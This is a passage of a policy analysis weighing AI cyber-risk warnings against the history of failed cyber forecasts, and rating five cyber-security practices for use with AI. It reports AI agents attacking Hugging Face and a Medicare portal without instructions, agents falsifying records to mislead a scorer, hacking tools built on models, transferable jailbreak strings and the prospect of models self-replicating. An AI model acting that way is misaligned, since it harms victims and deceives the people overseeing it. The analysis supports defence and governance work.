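- **June:** the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) said assumptions about cyber risk could become outdated "in months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026).
- **August:** OpenAI, Anthropic and others signed an open letter about a "limited window" to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on hospitals, technology firms and other companies. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window" to defend against AI cyber threats* counts more than 100 signatories.
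- **September:** Dario Amodei wrote that a swarm of agents could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not unreasonable".
- **November:** Attar and Habib (2026), in *Current Efforts Aren’t Enough to Slow the AI Cyber Virus*, said the investment firm Bridgewater was managing money on the assumption of a one-in-three chance of an "economically destabilizing attack" within a year.
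- **Later in November:** VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027*, a column for Axios, reported that more than 50 leaders in government, business, AI and cyber security all expected constant, highly disruptive attacks over the next 18 months.

The leaders who spoke to Axios mostly expect frequent outages and attacks that people learn to live with. Their forecast is closer to the slow accumulation of damage that Jeremy Epstein predicted in Pew's survey than to the single blow Panetta warned of, and it fits the cyber record much better. The failure of the Pearl Harbor forecasts is therefore little reason to doubt these leaders. It is a stronger reason to doubt Amodei's forecast about the internet, which is also about a sudden and enormous event.

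Several of the new warnings, unlike Panetta's, also have deadlines. By the end of 2027 we should know whether the attack Bridgewater warned of has happened, although Attar and Habib do not say how much damage would count as destabilising.

### Who gains from the warnings

The fourth premise is true of many of the people involved. AI companies sell cyber defence tools, and a frightening account of what a model can do also advertises the model. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that security experts suspected Anthropic of playing down the human part in the Chinese hacking campaign that used Claude. The article puts the AI's share at roughly 80–90%. One of the leaders VandeHei and Allen quote by name runs Booz Allen, which sells cyber security services to the US government.

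Many sceptics have interests too. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne, who says people are using cyber security as an excuse for "AI doomer arguments". He may be right, but his company sells protection against ordinary hackers, so it gains when customers worry about them instead of AI catastrophe.

People with no AI products to sell are also worried. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, a report for the news site The Record, Alexander Martin (2026) notes that the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, and China's top intelligence official have expressed concerns similar to those of the Five Eyes. These three have little to gain in common from such warnings, except perhaps bigger budgets for their agencies.

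A person's interest in a claim is a reason to check it, but doesn't show that it is false. OpenAI had an interest in minimising what its agents did at Hugging Face, yet it admitted the attack, and outside investigators examined the transcripts.

Amodei's forecast about the internet is weaker for a reason unrelated to his job. Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls it "not a credible warning" because it does not explain how the agents would break in, stay on the internet or escape the police.

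### What thirty quiet years are worth

Suppose someone in the mid-1990s thought two theories of cyber catastrophe were equally likely. The yearly hazard, or chance of a catastrophe in any one year, is 10% under the first and 1% under the second. Thirty years then pass without a catastrophe.

If the hazard is 10%, the chance of thirty quiet years in a row is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If it is 1%, the chance is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. By Bayes' rule, the belief in the high hazard should now be

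0.042 ÷ (0.042 + 0.740) ≈ 0.05.

So the probability of a high cyber hazard falls from 50% to about 5%. If AI risk had the same causes as cyber risk, the probability of a high AI hazard should fall just as far.

Now suppose there is only a 30% chance that the same causes govern AI risk, and that otherwise the cyber record tells us nothing about AI. Someone who began with equal belief in a 10% and a 1% hazard from AI should now believe in the high one to the extent of

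0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.50 ≈ 0.37.

The record of failed warnings therefore moves this person from 50% to about 37%. That is a real discount, but far too small to justify ignoring the warnings. Almost everything depends on the 30%:

| Chance that the same causes govern AI risk | Belief in the 10% hazard | Average yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 5.5% |
| 5% | 48% | 5.3% |
| 30% | 37% | 4.3% |
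| 60% | 23% | 3.1% |
| 100% | 5% | 1.5% |

Sceptics who dismiss warnings about AI because of the cyber record are in effect using the bottom row, while people who think the record is irrelevant are using the top row. The two groups could agree on the history of cyber security and still disagree about AI.

Even the 1% annual hazard in the bottom row adds up to a 26% chance of catastrophe over thirty years. Thirty quiet years are quite likely whether the annual hazard is 1% or 0.1%, so the record is poor evidence for distinguishing between small hazards. It is good evidence only against the view that a catastrophe was close.

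The calculation probably overstates even that evidence. It gives every year equal weight, but far fewer power stations and hospitals depended on networks in 1995 than in 2025. If only the last fifteen years count, the belief in a high cyber hazard falls only to about 19%, not to 5%.

AI's own record is much too short to settle the matter. One quiet year with models that can attack companies by themselves would lower a 50% belief in the 10% hazard to about 48%. A quiet year is stronger evidence against higher forecasts. If someone considered Bridgewater's one-in-three forecast and a 3% forecast equally likely to be right, one quiet year would reduce their belief in Bridgewater's figure to about 41%, and a destabilising attack would raise it to about 92%.

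### Which explanations of the quiet record survive AI

Whether the 30% should be higher or lower depends on why the cyber catastrophe did not happen and which AI catastrophe people have in mind. At least three dangers need separate treatment: people who use AI to attack computers, AI agents that carry out attacks they were not instructed to, and catastrophes that are not cyber, such as an engineered disease or a loss of human control over AI.

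| Explanation of the quiet cyber record | People attacking with AI | Agents outside their instructions | Engineered disease or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety does not depend wholly on computers** | Holds while manual substitutes remain | Holds while manual substitutes remain | Offers no protection from disease, and a loss of control might remove the substitutes |
| **Few actors have the strongest tools** | Weakening quickly | Does not help if those few actors run the agents | Depends on other things, such as laboratory skills |
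| **Defenders use the same tools** | Holds if they repair flaws fast enough | Holds if they repair flaws fast enough | Weak, since nobody can patch a human body |
| **Speed, intensity and control conflict** | Weaker, because AI saves time | Weaker, because an agent may not need control | Says nothing about disease |
| **Deterrence** | Holds for states, less for criminals and terrorists | Restrains developers, but probably not agents | Restrains states, but not an AI system out of control |

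The table leaves out the claim that the warnings themselves prevented an attack by prompting better defences. Sceptics cannot use that explanation because, if it is true, the absence of an attack is a reason to take warnings seriously.

### People who use AI to attack

Martin asked in the Blavatnik School of Government essay whether his three explanations would hold under AI. He thought the first would depend on our choices. People once predicted that self-driving cars would have replaced human drivers by now, but societies insisted on long testing first, and he hoped they would be as careful elsewhere. He also expected defenders to keep up if governments and security companies invested enough. He worried most about the spread of powerful tools, because some terrorist groups would not be as cautious as states and have so far lacked only the means.

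The second explanation has weakened since. On 13 November 2026 the FBI warned that criminals were using ARTEX, an open-source program first written for testing security. ARTEX connects existing models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek to hacking tools. Users choose a target, and the software works out how to break in. According to enikos.gr's *Κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, a Greek news report, the FBI found that hackers with ARTEX stole the details of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Others broke into a cloud backup provider and used its connections to try to enter more than 2,250 customers' Microsoft 365 systems. The program's author removed it from the code-sharing site GitHub in October, but people had already copied it.

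**More capable tools need not mean more attacks.** Saxe argues in *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks* that attackers use whatever gets them what they want most easily. Most already manage with stolen passwords, deceptive emails and well-known flaws, so a model that finds new flaws doesn't remove an obstacle for them. Using a new flaw against a real target also takes skill and equipment that the model may not supply. He adds that if capability alone caused attacks, free chatbots, cloned voices and faked videos should have produced a flood of fraud and misinformation, but the flood was much smaller than people predicted.

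A reader replied to Saxe with figures showing that reported US losses from internet fraud rose almost fivefold, from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025, or about 38% a year on average. But these figures cover every kind of online fraud and start before ChatGPT existed, so they do not show how much of the rise AI caused.

At first, events after the Five Eyes statement supported Saxe. In late September, Alexander Martin reported that software makers had been issuing security patches at a record rate since June, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

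By late November, however, TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* was relaying a Reuters account of security companies overwhelmed by requests for help. When one American company tried to give in to its attackers' demands, the attackers told it to wait until they had capacity. Attar and Habib, writing that month, say specialists had begun to call the previous month "Black October". They also find that attackers now exploit a flaw an average of 11 days after its disclosure, down from a month, and that the number of exploited flaws that had no patch roughly doubled after capable open-weight models came out in the summer.

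The counts behind this are uncertain. Attar and Habib compiled their series of incidents from company filings, public disclosures and press coverage, then adjusted it for late reports. Journalists write more about AI attacks when the subject is in the news, so part of the increase may reflect greater coverage. Attar and Habib also say that attacks are hard to track systematically.

Still, Saxe seems to have underestimated how soon the number of attacks would grow. He was more accurate about motives, because the criminals in these reports mostly want data and ransoms, as they did before.

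**Defenders have gained a lot from the same tools.** The Bloomberg Opinion editorial *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* reports that Anthropic's Project Glasswing found more than 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. On Linux, a Microsoft tool took about 22 minutes and $3.60 to check each suspected flaw. The editorial also cites Google's finding that monthly disclosures roughly doubled in the first half of 2026, while hackers had exploited only about 0.2% of the disclosed flaws.

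Google's figure is compatible with Bridgewater's, because a small share of a growing total can still be a growing number, and the period Google covers ends before most of the attacks that worry Attar and Habib. The 11-day average also covers only the few flaws that anyone exploited. For those few, 11 days is too short for many organisations, which take 30 to 60 days to repair a critical flaw.

Dave Chismon, a senior official at the National Cyber Security Centre, thinks AI currently helps attackers more, because defenders cannot yet use it as freely. One reason may be that a defender who installs a faulty patch can shut down the service they are protecting, while an attacker loses little if an attempt fails. Over two weeks in November, Microsoft's services failed around the world, US aviation authorities grounded flights, and Chase bank customers had trouble with their accounts. VandeHei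 and Allen attribute most of these failures to companies and government agencies trying to secure their systems, and TechRadar similarly blames rushed updates.

The outages resulted partly from preparations for the predicted attacks, so counting them as the first of those attacks would be a mistake.

**Two AI-assisted intrusions into government systems do not yet amount to a cyber Pearl Harbor.** Hackers using AI got into the CIA and other American intelligence agencies, and into Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. TechRadar reports that they did not reach the agencies' most critical information and apparently took no personal data from the department.

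A national blackout would be harder to cause. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* (2026), a Greek report on the Axios column, explains that the United States has thousands of electricity and other utility companies and no single switch for the grid, so even a successful attack would probably stay regional.

Manual control also still protects most physical systems, but companies may be giving some of it up. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Robert M. Lee (2026) warns that industry is adopting AI faster than it is learning to monitor the systems that run its plants. State-backed hackers are already mapping how those systems control physical equipment. Lee runs Dragos, which sells protection for such systems. If he is right, attackers are already doing the slow preparation that limited Russia's operations in Ukraine, and AI may shorten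 it.

Sabin (2026) reports in *How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber warfare* that government hackers are already working faster and at larger scale. Deterrence may still keep them from the most destructive attacks in peacetime.

For this danger, the old explanations have weakened, but most still apply. Someone who put the chance of shared causes at 60% would still give the high hazard a 23% probability. The figure could be lower if tools like ARTEX spread to people who want to destroy things, not just steal.

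### Agents that attack without instructions

In the Hugging Face incident, the agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack. Fear of retaliation may not restrain an agent. If other damage doesn't matter to its goal, an agent also may not need the careful control that slows state operations. Having the strongest models in the hands of only a few companies offers little protection, because those companies were running the agents that escaped.

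Sceptics reply that ordinary security would have stopped most of these incidents. Alexander Martin notes that the models mostly got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. Matt Hartman, a former official at the US cyber security agency CISA, told Johnson that companies can watch what their agents do, limit what they may access and detect unusual behaviour, with some loss of speed and capability. This is a good argument that companies can prevent such attacks, but weaker evidence that they will, since the leading AI companies had the expertise and the motive in 2026 and still failed several times.

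The worst version of this danger is an agent that nobody can switch off. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety, told CBS News that a deployed model could copy itself to thousands of computers. Matt Tait, a former employee of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, answered that there is "zero chance" of Anthropic's most capable models doing this, because they need machines found almost only in data centres.

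Tait is right that a frontier model could not hide on household computers, but "zero" is too strong. An agent with stolen money or passwords might rent or take over space in another company's data centre, and one copy of a large model might need only a few dozen chips, according to 2024 estimates. The agent could also direct simple malicious programs on many ordinary machines without copying itself to them. Data centre owners notice changes in their electricity use, so such an agent might not last long. Ciaran Martin wanted Amodei to explain, among other things, how long it would last.

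In 2025, the limits of AI's abilities were another reason for calm. Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped* quotes John Halstead of the Centre for the Governance of AI, who thought that breaking into the best-protected infrastructure required long autonomous work in unfamiliar systems, which AI could not yet do. The security technologist Bruce Schneier said early attempts to have AI break into a network by itself had given poor results. Within a year, agents had run the entire Hugging Face operation. Halstead was describing better-protected targets than Hugging Face, so he may still be right about those, but arguments that rely on what AI cannot do need frequent checking.

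Halstead also pointed out that past cyberattacks did modest damage relative to the size of the world economy. That argument again relies on the cyber record, which applies less to autonomous agents. A figure of around 30% for shared causes seems reasonable here, though nobody can defend the exact number.

### Disease and loss of human control

The cyber record is least informative about catastrophes that do not work through computers. An engineered disease would harm people directly, even if hospitals and airlines could manage well without their computers. Defenders would need vaccines, tests and protective equipment, which take time to make, and could not publish a repair that everyone installs within weeks.

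The history of biological weapons and laboratory accidents would be a better guide to this danger. If biological attacks have been rare because they require materials and practical skill, we need to know how much of that difficulty AI removes, and we cannot learn that from thirty years without a cyber Pearl Harbor.

Loss of human control has no comparable history, because no earlier software could pursue its own plans against the people running it. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, told Transformer that we have no database for estimating the risks of unprecedented systems and may feel safer than we are. She also doubts that we can wait for a failure and correct it afterwards. Cyber defenders have often done that, which is one reason they kept up with attackers.

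If there is only a 5% chance that the same causes apply, the cyber record lowers a 50% belief in the high hazard to 48%. This does not make the high hazard likely, because the 50% was an assumption. People who warn of extinction still have to give reasons for their own starting figure. Hinton's 10% over a decade is about 1% a year, which was the low hazard in the example, so the quiet cyber record would hardly count against his estimate even if that record were relevant.

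### Does talk of catastrophe distract from crime?

Some critics object instead that the warnings are a distraction. Johansmeyer thinks fear of extinction by AI diverts security staff from threats they already face. According to enikos.gr, The Washington Post has argued that worry about rogue machines and emergency switches draws attention away from people attacking each other with AI. In one of its examples, people sent more than 30 agents against a company, and the agents took only 14 minutes to overcome its defences, steal its data and lock its files for ransom.

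Rob T. Lee, a cyber security specialist (not the Lee who heads Dragos), makes a similar argument in *Secure What Is Already Here* (2026). When Hinton and others briefed US senators in September on the dangers of AI, Lee complained that nobody in the room worked in cyber security or investigated intrusions. He thinks the doom scenarios deserve investigation, but he wants people to talk less about them and more about the work at hand.

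He judges whether people believe the warnings by whether they are cashing in their retirement savings. This test is too strict, because someone who accepts Hinton's 10% still has, by their own estimate, about a 90% chance of being alive in ten years, other risks aside, and would then need the money.

The claim about distraction has some support. VandeHei and Allen report that until November the White House and Congress had focused more on safety regulations and data centres than on imminent cyber attacks. This doesn't show that fear of catastrophe was the cause, since data centre policy is mostly about electricity and investment. To show that, critics would need an example of money or staff being moved from fighting crime to preventing extinction.

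Whether the two compete also depends on the measure. Limiting what an agent can access helps against both criminals' agents and a company's own. A legal power to switch off hosted models would help if one of them escaped, but it would not stop a criminal from running ARTEX with an open-weight model. If governments put all their resources into that power, companies would remain exposed to the attacks they already face.

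## Which cyber security practices carry over to AI

Companies and governments already have routines for dealing with cyber attacks. Five are obvious candidates to copy for AI: emergency response teams, vulnerability disclosure, incident reporting, contact points between governments, and voluntary norms for states. Each depends on a condition that AI may not meet.

### Emergency response teams

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself between internet computers by guessing passwords and exploiting flaws in common software. It disabled over 6,000 computers, according to Bucknall and colleagues. Morris seems not to have intended this. His program checked whether a machine already had a copy, but one time in seven it installed another anyway, and the copies accumulated until the machines slowed to a halt.

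Programmers at Berkeley and MIT analysed the worm and had fixes ready within a day or so. Many sites did not receive them because they had disconnected from the network to protect themselves, which cut off their email. Within weeks the Pentagon's research agency set up a coordination centre, CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University so that people would have one place to report an attack and learn how to stop it.

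Other organisations then founded their own teams, which coordinated badly when another worm struck NASA's network in 1989. The next year, several of the teams created the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), which now has hundreds of members in companies, universities and governments.

When a bank's incident response team traces malicious traffic to a machine at a university abroad, it can look up the university's team and ask it to disconnect the machine. The university can do this without knowing who was behind the attack, so the practice works between countries that would never agree on whom to blame. The teams must trust each other with confidential details, though, and politics can damage that trust. FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in March 2022, the same month that ICANN refused to act against Russian domain names.

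AI mostly meets the condition, because people can stop an agent before they can explain its behaviour. Four days after Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion, OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible. A coordination centre could have sent Hugging Face's technical clues to every large developer on the first day and asked each to search its logs. That might have saved a few days, but only if OpenAI had searched properly.

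The existing teams would need two additions:

- **A team at each developer that can stop an agent at any hour.** The victim's team can close the way in, but the agent may go on to another target.
- **Advance approval for responders to use strong models.** Hugging Face's analysts lost time because hosted models took them for attackers.

Neither would require a new institution. Carnegie Mellon started a response team for AI security in 2023. If an attack uses an open-weight model, responders can still disconnect the machine it comes from, but the developer cannot stop the other copies.

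### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

Coordinated disclosure is a compromise between publishing a software flaw at once, which warns users but also helps attackers, and telling only the maker, who might do nothing. The finder tells the maker privately, sets a deadline, and publishes the details when the maker has a fix or the time runs out. CERT/CC normally allows 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days, plus another 30 for users to install the fix if the maker releases one in time.

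In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way to feed false answers to the resolvers that look up domain names, so that someone who typed a bank's address could land on a criminal's copy of the site. The weakness was in the protocol, so many companies' products had it. Kaminsky brought engineers from several of them together in March, and the companies released their patches on the same day in July. Someone revealed the details two weeks later, before Kaminsky had planned to, but the patches were already available.

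That patch made the flaw harder to exploit but did not remove it. Attackers had previously needed to guess one number out of 65,536. The patch made resolvers vary a second number too, which raised the possible combinations to up to about 4.3 billion. The lasting solution was DNSSEC, which few sites have adopted.

Disclosure works only if the maker can produce a fix that makes the attack at least impractical, and the fix reaches users before attackers make much use of the flaw.

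**When an AI system finds a flaw in ordinary software**, existing disclosure practice applies unchanged. The difficulty is that software makers now receive far more reports, while attackers exploit the few flaws they want within days. OpenAI's handling of a flaw in the Australian Medicare portal fell short of this practice. A finder normally notifies the owner first, because the deadline runs from that notice, but OpenAI had documented the flaw by 12 August and waited four more weeks to notify the owner.

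Flaws in the model itself are harder to fix. A jailbreak exploits how the model responds to language in general, so there may be no faulty line of code to correct. The developer can retrain the model or add a filter, but either may only lower the attacker's success rate. If a filter stops 99% of attempts, someone who makes 200 independent attempts still has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of getting through at least once. Kaminsky's patch also only lowered the attacker's odds, but by a factor of up to 65,536, compared with 100 for this filter.

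**The same flaw may turn up in other companies' models.** In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used open-weight models to find strings of apparent nonsense that made those models answer forbidden requests. Some of the strings also worked on hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers warned the companies before publishing. A company could block those strings, but the same method could generate new ones. Kaminsky's flaw also affected many products, but their makers could agree on one repair.

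Finders and developers also lack an accepted measure of how serious a flaw in a model is. Software flaws are scored from 0 to 10, and people use the scores even though they dispute them. A common scale might not have settled the disagreement over the Fable jailbreak, but Anthropic and US officials would at least have been judging its severity by the same measure.

When the developer of a hosted model improves a safeguard, every user gets the new version at once. Ordinary software can stay vulnerable after a fix is released. WannaCry, for example, could spread because many organisations had not installed an existing patch.

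No one can patch every copy of a model once its weights are published. The developer can fix the flaw in its next release, but people who want the old behaviour will keep the old file, and they can often remove its safeguards without a jailbreak. Publishing the flaw then informs attackers but gives defenders no patch to install. Privately warning businesses that run the model is still worthwhile, because they can add their own filters or replace it.

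### Incident reporting

Response teams can help only with incidents they hear about, and a company that has been attacked may prefer to keep quiet. Many governments therefore require organisations to report incidents. The EU's NIS2 directive covers organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health, and some digital services. These organisations must send a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month. The first warning lets the authorities alert others quickly, and the later reports can correct it.

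Developers of frontier AI face newer rules on reporting incidents. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice from 2025 sets deadlines. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and its amended text largely follows SB 53.

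| Rule | What triggers a report | Who receives it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| **NIS2** (cyber, EU) | An incident that causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss, or considerable damage to others | National response team or regulator | 24 hours, then 72 hours |
| **Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act** (cyber, US) | A substantial incident, or payment of a ransom | CISA, the federal cyber security agency | 72 hours, or 24 hours for a ransom, once CISA's detailed rule applies |
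| **EU code of practice** (AI) | A serious incident in which the company's model was involved | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cyber security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| **SB 53** (AI, California) | A "critical safety incident" | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
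| **RAISE Act** (AI, New York) | Much the same as in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

The trigger for reporting an incident matters more than the deadline. Under SB 53, theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model is reportable only if it results in death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" is also reportable, but the law defines that as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around controls or monitoring, if it does so outside a test designed to bring this out and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

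Under these definitions OpenAI probably had no duty to tell California about the Medicare intrusion, since nobody was hurt and the damage was small. The attack on Hugging Face is less clear, because the agents falsified records to mislead a scorer. That might count as deceiving the developer, but lawyers could dispute whether it materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. NIS2 would be much more likely to cover comparable intrusions at the organisations it regulates, because it includes incidents that could have caused severe disruption but didn't.

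The EU code comes closer to the cyber model because a serious cyber security breach is enough to require a report. If OpenAI had followed the code's five-day limit, counting from 12 August, it would have reported the Medicare intrusion by 17 August, more than three weeks before it told Australia. But that report would have gone to EU officials in Brussels. None of the three AI rules is designed to make a developer warn a foreign victim.

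This gap matters less in cyber security because the organisation that reports an incident is usually the victim. When an AI agent breaks into a system, its developer may be the only one who knows. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic first reached in July had noticed that Claude had broken in. A duty to warn the victim would therefore be the most useful change to the AI rules.

A duty to report also depends on the company knowing about an incident. All these deadlines start from some form of discovery, so none would have helped between 18 June, when the agent entered the Medicare portal, and August, when OpenAI found out. Developers would also need a duty to search their logs for incidents.

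Anthropic's review gives a rough indication of whether a wider reporting trigger would overwhelm regulators. It found unauthorised access in 6 of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500, and these made up three incidents. A rule requiring a report for each such incident would have produced three reports from the company. The review covered only one company's cyber tests, and customers use its models far more than that, so regulators might start with intrusions by a developer's own agents.

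### Contact points between governments

Governments also need to be able to contact each other. The UN's directory of contacts for cyber incidents opened in May 2024 with a standard template for messages, and states have agreed on how to update the entries and periodically test them, according to Meyer. The tests matter because an official may change jobs, leaving a number that nobody answers.

The record of older hotlines is mixed. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to also use a link between their nuclear risk centres for cyber incidents. On 31 October 2016 the Obama administration used it to warn Russia about interference in the presidential election. The message arrived, but outsiders cannot tell whether it changed Russia's behaviour. China cut several military channels with the United States in August 2022, after the speaker of the House of Representatives visited Taiwan. Six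 months later, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after US forces shot down a Chinese balloon.

A contact point works only if each side would rather prevent a misunderstanding than display anger. Rivals have this interest when AI accidents happen, because a government that finds an American AI agent inside its power grid may mistake it for a deliberate American attack.

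It still took the United States and China almost three years to agree to an AI channel. The first high-level talks were in California in 2023. At the next round, in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and changed the subject to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Later that year, both governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing the talks, but alarm in both capitals about Anthropic's Mythos revived the idea in May 2026.

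*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and left chip controls out of it. Days later, after a summit in Washington, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, quotes both announcements, which match closely except that the White House wrote "SI", for the president's preferred term "super intelligence", where Beijing wrote "AI".

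The leaders had agreed on a channel before anyone had designed it. On 3 October the United States was still preparing to propose a notification system (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). In November Bessent said that the United States and China were establishing a direct link for prompt warnings, and that he expected them to compare ways of testing models before release (speech quoted in Sputnik, 2026, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*). Public statements still did not explain who would staff the link or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

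Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI. They announced no major breakthrough, and new American limits on China's access to AI technology had come only days earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's United Daily News, dates the next round of AI talks to 27 November. Before then, neither government had announced any use of the channel.

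Specialists disagree about what should trigger a warning. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge suggests one likely trigger is an agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

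If the portal that OpenAI's agent entered in June had been Chinese, Triolo's test would have required a warning and Chan's would not have. The two governments would use the channel more often under Triolo's test, which would show before a crisis whether it works. But a rival would also learn something from each notice about what American models can do and how they fail, and Triolo himself thinks the channel's survival depends on how it protects sensitive information. Chan's test would be easier for both governments to accept, but the channel might go unused for years.

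Triolo adds that each government first needs a domestic rule requiring companies to report serious incidents. Without one, an official in Washington could have a working line to Beijing and not know that an American AI agent was inside a Chinese network. The UN directory is also limited for AI because it connects governments, not companies. A company that wants to warn a foreign agency has to go through its own government or a response team, or find an address itself, as OpenAI did.

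### Voluntary norms for states

The eleven UN norms are meant to restrain states, but states that break them face no penalty. Experts from Russia, China and the United States were all in the group that agreed on the norms in mid-2015. Under norm (f), states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure or impair its service to the public. In December 2015, Russian hackers cut off power to part of western Ukraine.

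| Case | Does it breach norm (f)? | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| **Ukraine's power grid**, 2015 and 2016 | Yes, the hackers deliberately cut a public service | EU sanctions on the responsible Russian unit in 2020 |
| **NotPetya**, 2017 | Very probably, though much of the damage was outside the intended target | Public accusations, American criminal charges, and EU and US sanctions |
| **Albanian government services**, 2022 | Yes, if the services count as critical infrastructure, as Albania says | Albania broke off relations with Iran, and the United States imposed sanctions |
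| **Chinese access to American infrastructure**, made public in 2023 | Unclear, because the hackers got in but caused no known disruption | Public warnings, and an FBI operation against the hackers' network of hijacked routers |

The accused governments deny responsibility. American agencies say the intruders in the Chinese case had been inside some networks for at least five years. Meyer believes that states widely place malware in rivals' power grids, transport controls and water systems, and he sees this as evidence that they have often ignored the norms. The American press has reported similar operations by the United States inside Russia's grid. Norm (f) refers to damage and impaired service, so it does not clearly forbid preparations of this kind.

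This record gives little reason to expect that a norm will stop a state that sees a military advantage in breaking it. The norms may still have prevented some attacks, but nobody can count the attacks that states decided against.

Defenders reply that the norms were never meant to work alone. When a government breaks a norm it has accepted, others can cite that norm to condemn the act and justify sanctions. The Albanian case supports this argument. The White House accused Iran of disregarding the norm against damaging infrastructure that serves the public, and sanctions followed two days later.

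It is less certain whether blame and sanctions then change behaviour. Sandworm, the unit the EU sanctioned in 2020, caused another blackout in Ukraine in October 2022, though by then Russia was fighting a full-scale war and had little to lose from more sanctions. Pressure seems to have worked better when the threatened penalty was specific. In 2015, facing possible American sanctions, Xi Jinping agreed with Barack Obama that neither government would steal commercial secrets through computer networks. The following year, the security company FireEye reported a sharp fall in Chinese intrusions. However, the fall had begun in 2014, before the agreement, and American officials later accused China of breaking it.

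A norm used this way needs wording precise enough to show a breach and evidence that outsiders can see. A blackout provides that evidence because millions of people may notice it. The nearest AI equivalent lacks both so far. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Without a text, neither side can quote the other's promise. Even with one, a foreign government could hardly tell from a missile's flight whether an officer had considered the decision or had just approved a machine's recommendation.

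The method would be better suited to promises about conduct with visible results. States could, for example, agree not to let AI agents interfere with hospitals or power grids, and to help stop any agent that does. Unlike norm (f), such a norm should not depend on intent. Meyer's organisation, ICT4Peace, proposes that states regularly review each other's compliance, as they do on human rights. A review would not force anyone to comply, but governments would have to answer questions in public.

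### The five practices rated

Disclosure has two rows because the answer depends on whether the developer still controls the model.

| Practice | Condition that makes it work | Rating for AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Emergency response teams** | Teams can stop an attack without agreeing on who is to blame | Usable | The same holds for agents, provided that each developer has a team able to shut its own down |
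| **Vulnerability disclosure, hosted models** | The maker can produce a fix and get it to users | Usable with changes | A fix reaches everyone at once but may only lower the odds of an attack, and other companies' models may share the flaw |
| **Vulnerability disclosure, published weights** | As above | Misleading | Nobody can repair the copies, so publication may help attackers more than defenders |
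| **Incident reporting** | Someone who must report knows of the incident, and the trigger covers it | Usable with changes | State laws leave out many near-misses, and developers need duties to search their logs and warn victims |
| **Contact points between governments** | Each side has something to report and wants to prevent a misunderstanding | Usable with changes | Rivals share the interest, but governments must first learn of incidents from their companies and agree on a threshold |
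| **Voluntary norms for states** | Others can see a breach and make it costly | Misleading as a means of restraint | States broke the cyber norms when it suited them; norms are still useful as a standard for blame where breaches are visible |
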